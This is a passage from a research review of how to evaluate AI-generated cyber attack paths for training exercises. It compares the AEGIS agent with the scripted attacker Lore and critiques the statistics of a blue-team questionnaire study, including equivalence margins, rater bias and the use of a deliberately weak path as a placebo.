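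Testers can handle this by first checking whether the tool's library contains a complete path, then reporting the two groups of networks separately. Suppose there are ten networks, and the tool's library covers four of them:

| | Tool solves | Agent solves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four networks the library covers | 4 | 3 |
| Six networks it doesn't cover | 0 | 4 |

The agent wins seven to four overall, but the tool is more dependable where it works. An organiser with these results would use the tool where possible and the agent for everything else. FOI is moving towards this combination. Holm and Helgeson say they are adding language models to Lore for problems that have no general solution, such as finding a flaw in an organisation's own script.

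Scripted tools can also serve as a baseline for the traces an attack leaves. In a case study, *AttackMate* (2026) found that its scripted tool produced logs closer to a human attacker's than standard emulation tools did. AttackMate would therefore be a better comparison than CALDERA for testing whether AEGIS's traces look realistic.

### Lore as a repeatable opponent

Lore has already attacked live defenders in exercises with professional log analysts, for which Holm and Helgeson cite a 2025 paper by Holm and Teodor Sommestad. Holm and Helgeson say that, to their knowledge, no other tool has fully automated the attacker's actions in such an exercise. AEGIS had a different role at CIDeX, where it supplied attack paths in advance.

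*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, September 2026) tested automated defenders that could shut machines down or isolate them. Using a scripted attacker, Lore, made it possible to repeat a two-hour attack on a network of 37 machines 134 times, with the network restored before each run.

The researchers used Lore's log of which of its actions had succeeded as the ground truth for scoring the defenders. The log comes from the attacking tool itself, so it isn't strictly an independent verifier. But ordinary software writes the log, it is stored in a part of the range that the defenders can't reach, and no language model has to interpret it.

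The researchers ran Lore in two configurations. In the guided one, they told it to ignore machines that were off the fastest route to a payroll server. In the exploratory one, it had more actions available and chose its targets more randomly. They added up the cost of compromised machines and the cost of disruption caused by the defence, so lower numbers are better. These are the averages with simulated staff at work on the network:

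| Defender | Guided attack | Exploratory attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Best automated defender | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The human figures come from only five people, three facing the guided attack and two the exploratory one. Against the guided attack, the three did about twice as well as the best automated defender, but no better than having no defender. Guided Lore took few valuable machines, so almost any response did more harm than it prevented. Without the no-defender row ("none"), a reader would have taken the human result for a success. A test of attack planners needs an equally simple baseline, such as the fixed-order script.

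Lore's configuration also affected the defenders' scores more than either the simulated staff or changes to the network did. A claim that an agent is better than Lore therefore means little unless the tester reports how Lore was set up. The guided version is the fairer comparison for an agent with white-box access, because both use knowledge of the network.

### Seventeen teams' defence plans

If experts differ as much as the ten professionals did, the best baseline is a group of experts. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* (Sarjakivi and Moilanen, 2026) compared machine-made plans with those of many human teams, although the plans were for defence. It used Locked Shields 2025, where 17 blue teams had received the same scenario and orders. Sarjakivi had led the Finnish team that won the exercise in 2022.

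One study tested five planning agents, ranging from one with a simple prompt to one that could rehearse its plan against an imagined enemy, and ran each with three models. Three professionals who had led national teams at the exercise scored the plans. The best agent, which had the relevant background material in its instructions, scored 7 out of 10. The more elaborate agent with the rehearsal tool made this agent's plan worse because it focused on partly invented details and lost the full list of what it had to defend.

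The agents were good at deciding what to protect but poor at deciding how many people they needed. On average, they proposed teams 85% smaller than the real ones. A small team isn't necessarily a mistake, since the high-performing teams were 23% smaller than average, but the agents' teams were far smaller than that. It would have been hard to tell a bad choice from an unusual one if the comparison had included only one human team instead of 17.

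Three features of the study would need to change before anyone used it as a model for attack paths:

- The researchers didn't have the teams' original plans. They reconstructed the main decisions from reports written after the exercise, when the teams already knew what had happened.
- The experts scored only the machine-made plans. Without scores for the human plans, nobody can say whether 7 out of 10 is better or worse than a typical team would get.
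- They ran each combination of agent and model three times and kept the best response. The scores therefore describe an agent with a person choosing among its attempts. Sarjakivi and Moilanen found that results varied a lot between runs, so a single attempt would probably score lower.

The same design would take too much labour for full exercise scenarios, since 17 human-written scenarios at 15 person-months each would take 255 person-months. A smaller task would be feasible. Organisers could give six red teamers full access to the network and five days each to produce one working path. This would take 30 person-days, about a twentieth of what the two CIDeX scenarios took. AEGIS would get the same five days, and the organisers would count every search and record the operators' hours. Experts would then score all the paths without knowing who or what had produced them. With six human paths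 to compare, they could tell whether AEGIS's path falls within the normal range for experts, and one unusually good or bad red teamer wouldn't decide the result.

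## Whether the path trains defenders

An attack path that reaches its goal every time can still teach a blue team very little. Defenders would have nothing to work out if every step in the invented company set off an alert identifying the machine and the technique, and they would have no way to begin if the only traces were in logs that nobody collects. A path can also be unbelievable. If an intruder spends two days reaching the account server, then ignores it and changes a picture on the home page, defenders have no reason to ask what the attacker wants, and they need to be in the habit of asking that when they face a real attacker.

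Tung and colleagues asked the blue teams at CIDeX 2025 to rate the scenarios they had faced. The ratings of AEGIS's scenarios and the human-written ones were almost identical, and the researchers concluded that AEGIS's paths can substitute for human-written ones. But a worse scenario might not have received lower ratings on this questionnaire, and nobody measured what the defenders had learned.

### Twelve questions

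The questionnaire has 12 statements, which participants rate from 1 to 7. Each belongs to one of four qualities:

| Quality | What it means | Examples of the statements, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived learning | How well participants think the scenario prepared them | I understand better how to respond to this kind of threat. I'm more confident that I could do my job in a real incident. |
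| Engagement | How much attention and interest they gave it | It would have been hard to distract me. I wanted to know what the attacker would do next. |
| Believability | How easily they could treat the attack as real | The attacker's steps followed logically from one another. The attack was a credible threat to this organisation. |
| Challenge | How much it demanded of them | I had to think about many things at once. I had to think hard about what to try first in the time available. |

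According to the theory behind the questionnaire, a scenario's believability and challenge make people engage with it, and engagement helps them learn. A scenario can be believable in this sense without perfectly imitating a real intruder. Tung and colleagues cite research on medical simulators in which simple equipment taught well as long as it made the same mental demands as the real task.

The questionnaire's engagement questions are adapted from a scale for distance learning, and its challenge questions from one for video games. It also draws on Holm and Sommestad's earlier questionnaire, which had only one question each for learning and realism.

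### Three scenarios for each team

Every team faced the two human-written scenarios. Teams 1 to 3 also faced AEGIS's scenario A, and teams 4 to 6 faced scenario B. The participants filled in the questionnaire during the purple-team review.

Of the 129 people who had faced an AEGIS scenario, 84 responded. The researchers excluded nine for incomplete attendance or invalid identifiers, which left 75, 8 to 17 from each team. Each rated three scenarios, which gave 150 ratings of human-written scenarios and 75 of AEGIS's.

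The participants didn't know which scenario came from AEGIS, so their opinions of AI couldn't directly affect their ratings. The researchers also balanced the order of the scenarios and of the questions, so that boredom or comparison with the previous scenario wouldn't always affect the same one. They describe this balancing as part of the questionnaire and don't say which scenario each team faced on each day.

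Every person rated all three scenarios, which makes the comparison fairer because someone who gives high marks to everything raises the scores on both sides. But each team had two human-written scenarios and only one from AEGIS, so the ratings are evidence about substituting an AEGIS scenario for one human-written scenario in three. If every path came from AEGIS, the teams might start to recognise patterns such as its reliance on published exploits.

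### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose ten people rate one scenario and ten others rate a second. The second is really half a point worse, and the ratings in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of one point. An ordinary significance test would miss the difference about four times out of five. "No significant difference" can therefore mean either that two scenarios are alike or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

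Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the researchers had based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that there is a difference large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. No study can show that a difference is exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a margin, the size at which a difference would start to matter. Tung and colleagues chose half the standard deviation of their ratings, or about half a point on the seven-point scale.

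They then ran two one-sided tests for each quality. One tests whether the data rule out AEGIS's scenarios being worse by half a standard deviation or more, and the other tests whether the data rule out their being better by that much. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the true difference lies within the margin. They can equivalently check that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at one end.

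AEGIS's scenarios scored 0.027 points lower on perceived learning. The published interval implies a standard error (the typical error in such an estimate) of about 0.147 points. The result is 0.473 points, or 3.2 standard errors, from the lower edge of the margin. If AEGIS's scenarios were really half a point worse, fewer than one in a thousand studies would produce a result this close to zero.

The other three results were similar:

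| Quality | Human mean | AEGIS mean | Difference in standard deviations | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived learning | 5.51 | 5.48 | −0.026 | −0.27 to 0.22 |
| Challenge | 5.51 | 5.50 | −0.015 | −0.24 to 0.21 |
| Engagement | 5.40 | 5.44 | +0.040 | −0.19 to 0.27 |
| Believability | 5.69 | 5.66 | −0.032 | −0.26 to 0.20 |

### Half a standard deviation

The margin comes from medicine. Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich (2003), in *Interpretation of Changes in Health-related Quality of Life*, reviewed 38 studies of the smallest difference that matters on patients' quality-of-life questionnaires, and described half a standard deviation as a remarkably universal estimate of it. Tsujimoto et al. (2022) found much less agreement, with just over half of the smallest important changes they examined falling between 0.2 and 0.8 standard deviations. Neither study shows how large a difference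 in ratings would matter to someone organising a cyber defence exercise.

Even if half a standard deviation were the smallest difference that matters, the margin should probably be narrower. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) points out that a negligible difference should be smaller than the smallest one that matters. It also strongly discourages choosing a margin after seeing the data, and Tung and colleagues don't say when they chose theirs.

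This matters less than it might because the differences were small. All four published intervals would fit inside a margin of 0.3, but none inside 0.2. The intervals may also be wider than necessary. Lakens gives one formula for ratings by different people and another for repeated ratings by the same people. The AEGIS intervals match those from the first formula to two decimal places, although Tung and colleagues say their model accounted for repeated ratings. Each person's three ratings were very similar, so an analysis that took this into account should give intervals of only about 0.1 points either side of the estimate, and all four would then fit inside a margin of 0.2.

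### Generous and strict raters

At CIDeX, 76% to 83% of the variance in the ratings came from differences between raters. For example, one defender might give the three scenarios 6.4, 6.6 and 6.5, while another gives them 4.4, 4.6 and 4.3. The other 17% to 24% of the variance included chance as well as any real differences between scenarios. A typical person's ratings varied by only 0.4 to 0.5 points around that person's own average, so a half-point difference between scenarios would have been large by these raters' standards.

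Tung and colleagues estimate that their study had more than a 90% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. In that calculation, they count the 225 ratings as only about 87 independent ones because ratings from the same person resemble one another. This adjustment makes sense for estimating an average rating but is too strict for comparing scenarios, because a rater's generosity cancels out when the same person rates both. The study had enough people to compare the ratings, but having more people fill in the same questionnaire wouldn't show whether the questionnaire can detect a bad scenario.

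Many ratings were also near the top of the scale. Average responses ranged from 5.0 to 5.7, and on 11 of the 12 questions more than 15% of responses were the maximum. Someone who gives a good scenario 7 can't give a better one 8, so the scale could hide an advantage for the human-written scenarios, though people could still mark a poor scenario down. The researchers reply that their factor analysis used methods suited to responses that bunch near the maximum, but those methods can't recover preferences that the scale didn't let people express.

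The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer alike, to check whether the 12 questions measure four qualities. The four-factor model fitted the responses well, and every question was most strongly linked to the quality it was meant to measure. One standard method suggested three factors, but the researchers kept four because the theory specified four, the model fitted better, and the result was stable when they split the data at random. Answers to the questions within each quality were also consistent enough to pass the usual reliability tests.

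However, the four qualities were hard to tell apart, with correlations between them of 0.83 to 0.90. Challenge and perceived learning correlated most strongly, sharing about 81% of their variance. The four equivalence results are therefore closer to one general opinion of the scenario measured four times than to four independent confirmations. Tung and colleagues largely accept this. They describe a general dimension of scenario quality and estimate that the separate qualities add 15% of variance of their own.

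These replies show that people answered consistently, but not that their answers depended on the scenario. Since most of the variance lay between raters, the correlations mainly show that people who give high marks for one quality give high marks for the others. The questions would also look reliable if each person simply rated everything generously or harshly. To separate this habit from reactions to the scenario, the researchers could subtract each person's average from their ratings and see whether what remains still forms four groups.

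### Six teams and 54 missing people

The members of a team went through each scenario together, so their opinions of it aren't fully independent. If one team's monitoring failed during the AEGIS scenario, all its members might rate that scenario lower. The equivalence test allowed for differences between participants but, as described, not between teams.

A cautious analysis would treat each team's difference between AEGIS and human scenarios as one data point, giving six in total. The 90% interval would still fit inside the half-point margin if the standard deviation of those differences were no more than about 0.55 points. That seems likely, given how little most people's ratings varied, but confirming it would require results by team, which the study doesn't report.

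The two AEGIS scenarios raise a similar problem, because they would average out to no difference if scenario A were half a point worse than the human-written ones and scenario B half a point better. The researchers found no significant difference in how the two groups of teams responded, but acknowledge the test had limited power. The equivalence test was supposed to replace this kind of "no significant difference" result. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because different teams faced A and B.

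Non-response is less of a problem for the comparison than for the average ratings. The final sample leaves out 54 of the 129 people, or 42%. If people who disliked the exercise were less likely to respond, the average ratings are too high for both kinds of scenario. The comparison would be biased only if the missing people rated AEGIS's scenarios, relative to the human-written ones, differently from the people who responded. On perceived learning, they would have had to prefer the human-written scenarios by about 1.2 points on average to bring the overall difference to half a point.

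### Would a bad scenario have scored lower?

A questionnaire on which good and bad scenarios get similar scores will make any two scenarios look equivalent. This is the most serious problem with the study, and neither a larger sample nor a better response rate would fix it.

Drug researchers have long dealt with the same problem. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US medicines regulator, warns that two treatments also look similar if neither works in the trial. It uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. An insensitive measure produces the result that researchers hope for in an equivalence study, whereas it would make a study designed to find a difference fail.

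Ordinary mistakes can also push the results towards equivalence. The CIDeX participants rated three scenarios from memory after a three-day exercise, and some may have confused one attack with another. If a third of them had swapped the AEGIS scenario with one of the human-written ones, a true difference of 0.8 points would have appeared as 0.4. Nothing in the study suggests that so many did. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that ratings given afterwards may differ from people's experience at the time.

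Since participants didn't rate the larger human-written scenarios higher, Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler paths may be enough for training. They could well be right, since defenders see the traces of an attack and not the red team's list of techniques. Four machines may also give a team as much as it can handle in the time available. But participants could have given the same ratings if the questionnaire didn't capture the difference between the scenarios.

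Trial designers can usually cite earlier studies in which the same measure separated good treatments from bad. The AEGIS questionnaire is new, so there are no such studies for it. It adapts scales that have been used in other fields, but that doesn't show that defenders' ratings respond to the quality of an attack path.

The existing data could provide a first check, because all 75 respondents rated both human-written scenarios and the two attacks had very different structures. Tung and colleagues combine these scenarios in every comparison and never compare them with each other. Given how little each person's ratings varied, comparing them would probably detect an average difference of about 0.2 points, leaving aside any differences between teams.

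A clear difference would show that the questionnaire responds to something about a scenario. If there were none, the comparison couldn't show whether the two scenarios were equally good or the questionnaire was insensitive. To find out, the researchers would need a scenario they already know to be worse.

### A deliberately weak path

Medical trials use a placebo for this purpose. The EMA describes a trial with three groups, given the new treatment, the established treatment or a placebo. If the established treatment beats the placebo, the trial can detect a real effect, so similar results for the two treatments are evidence that the new one works too.

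An exercise could use a deliberately weak path as its placebo. The organisers would decide in advance what makes it weak and which rating should fall:

| Weakness | How to create it | Rating that should fall most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too easy | An alert names every machine and technique, and the attacker stops at the first machine | Challenge |
| Too obscure | The monitoring keeps no record of the middle steps | Perceived learning |
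| Unbelievable | The attacker gains control of the domain, then does something pointless | Believability |

The third column also tests whether the four qualities are separate. If a pointless attack lowered all four ratings equally, the questionnaire could show that a scenario was bad but not what was wrong with it.

One weak path would be enough for a first trial. It has to run without technical faults, because participants would mark down a scenario that broke. AEGIS produced more paths than the organisers used. If they rejected any as poor exercises, one of those would be a good candidate, and using it would also show whether blue teams notice the difference the organisers saw.

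The researchers could also use the weak path to choose the margin. Suppose participants gave the human-written scenarios an average of 5.5 and the weak path 5.2. With a large enough sample and a margin of half a point, the weak path would also count as equivalent, and the test would be worthless. To avoid this problem, the FDA limits the margin to the smallest advantage that the established treatment reliably has over a placebo. If the human-written scenarios reliably beat the weak path by at least one point, a margin of 0.4 would ensure that AEGIS's scenarios kept at least 60% of that advantage. Nobody knows how large the advantage really is, so the half-point margin could be strict or far too generous.

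A weak scenario would give a blue team a few hours of poor training. Regulators face a harder problem with placebos, which can deny patients a treatment that works. The organisers could run the weak scenario during a rehearsal and explain its purpose in the review afterwards.

A weak path would also help test the idea of an ideal level of challenge, which implies that an attack can be too hard as well as too easy. In the CIDeX ratings, engagement rose with challenge, and the researchers found no sign of a point beyond which more challenge put people off. But all the scenarios had been chosen for a real exercise, so the ratings may not include any attack that was much too hard.

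### Feeling prepared and being prepared

The questionnaire measures how much people think they learned. One of its two questions on this asks about confidence, which an easy attack can raise without improving anyone's skill. A blue team that catches a clumsy intruder within ten minutes may leave the exercise feeling ready for a real incident, while a team that missed half of a difficult attack may feel less ready, even if the review taught it what to look for next time.

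Tung and colleagues accept that perceived and actual learning can differ in classrooms. They argue that simulation followed by a review is different, because people get concrete feedback on their performance and can judge themselves more accurately. They also cite research linking perceived learning to whether people apply their training. The argument is plausible, since a review shows defenders what they missed. But the participants responded during the review, and the study did not measure performance, so their judgement can't be checked. Even people who judge their own progress fairly well may not be able to tell which of three scenarios caused it.

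The researchers point out that measures such as the accuracy of incident reports can't show whether a scenario felt realistic. That is a good reason to keep the questionnaire, but an exercise can record performance too:

| Outcome | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detection | Time from a step in the attack to the team's first correct report of it | A fast detection may only mean that the step was obvious |
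| Accuracy of incident reports | Compare the team's account with the runbook | A longer attack gives the team more to miss |
| Performance in a later exercise | Give every team the same new attack and score its response | Teams differ in skill and may train in between |

The organisers know when each step took place, so the first two measures need little extra work. If a team never detects a step, the detection time should count as longer than the exercise, just as an agent's failed runs count as taking longer than the time limit. Assessing a team's reports requires both the share of compromised machines it found and the share of its claims that were right. If the attacker took four machines and the team reported five, three of them correctly, these figures are 75% and 60%.

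Both measures depend on the difficulty of the attack as well as the skill of the team, so a team that detects AEGIS's attack sooner than a human-written one hasn't necessarily learned more from it. Performance on a common attack afterwards is better evidence of learning, but at CIDeX it couldn't show whether AEGIS's scenarios or the human-written ones taught teams more, because every team trained on both. To compare them, the organisers would have to randomly assign some teams to train only on AEGIS's scenarios and others only on human-written ones, then have people who don't know the assignments score every team on the common attack.

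Six teams would be too few. With three teams in each group, there is a 10% probability that every result in one group will be higher than every result in the other by chance, as with the runs of OpenHands and Cochise. With four teams in each group, the probability is about 3%. Showing that the groups are equivalent would take far more teams. Lakens calculates that an 80% chance of showing equivalence within half a standard deviation requires 70 independent results in each group, even when there is no true difference. If each team supplies one result, that requires 140 teams, but Locked Shields had 16 in 2026.

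Testing defenders individually would make it easier to reach the required sample size. After the training, each defender could receive logs from an unfamiliar attack and have an hour to write down what happened. Large exercises already have enough participants for 70 people in each group, though the test would need more than that because teammates share their training, so their results aren't independent. Individual testing would also show when one strong analyst had solved the attack while the rest of the team watched, which a team score would hide.
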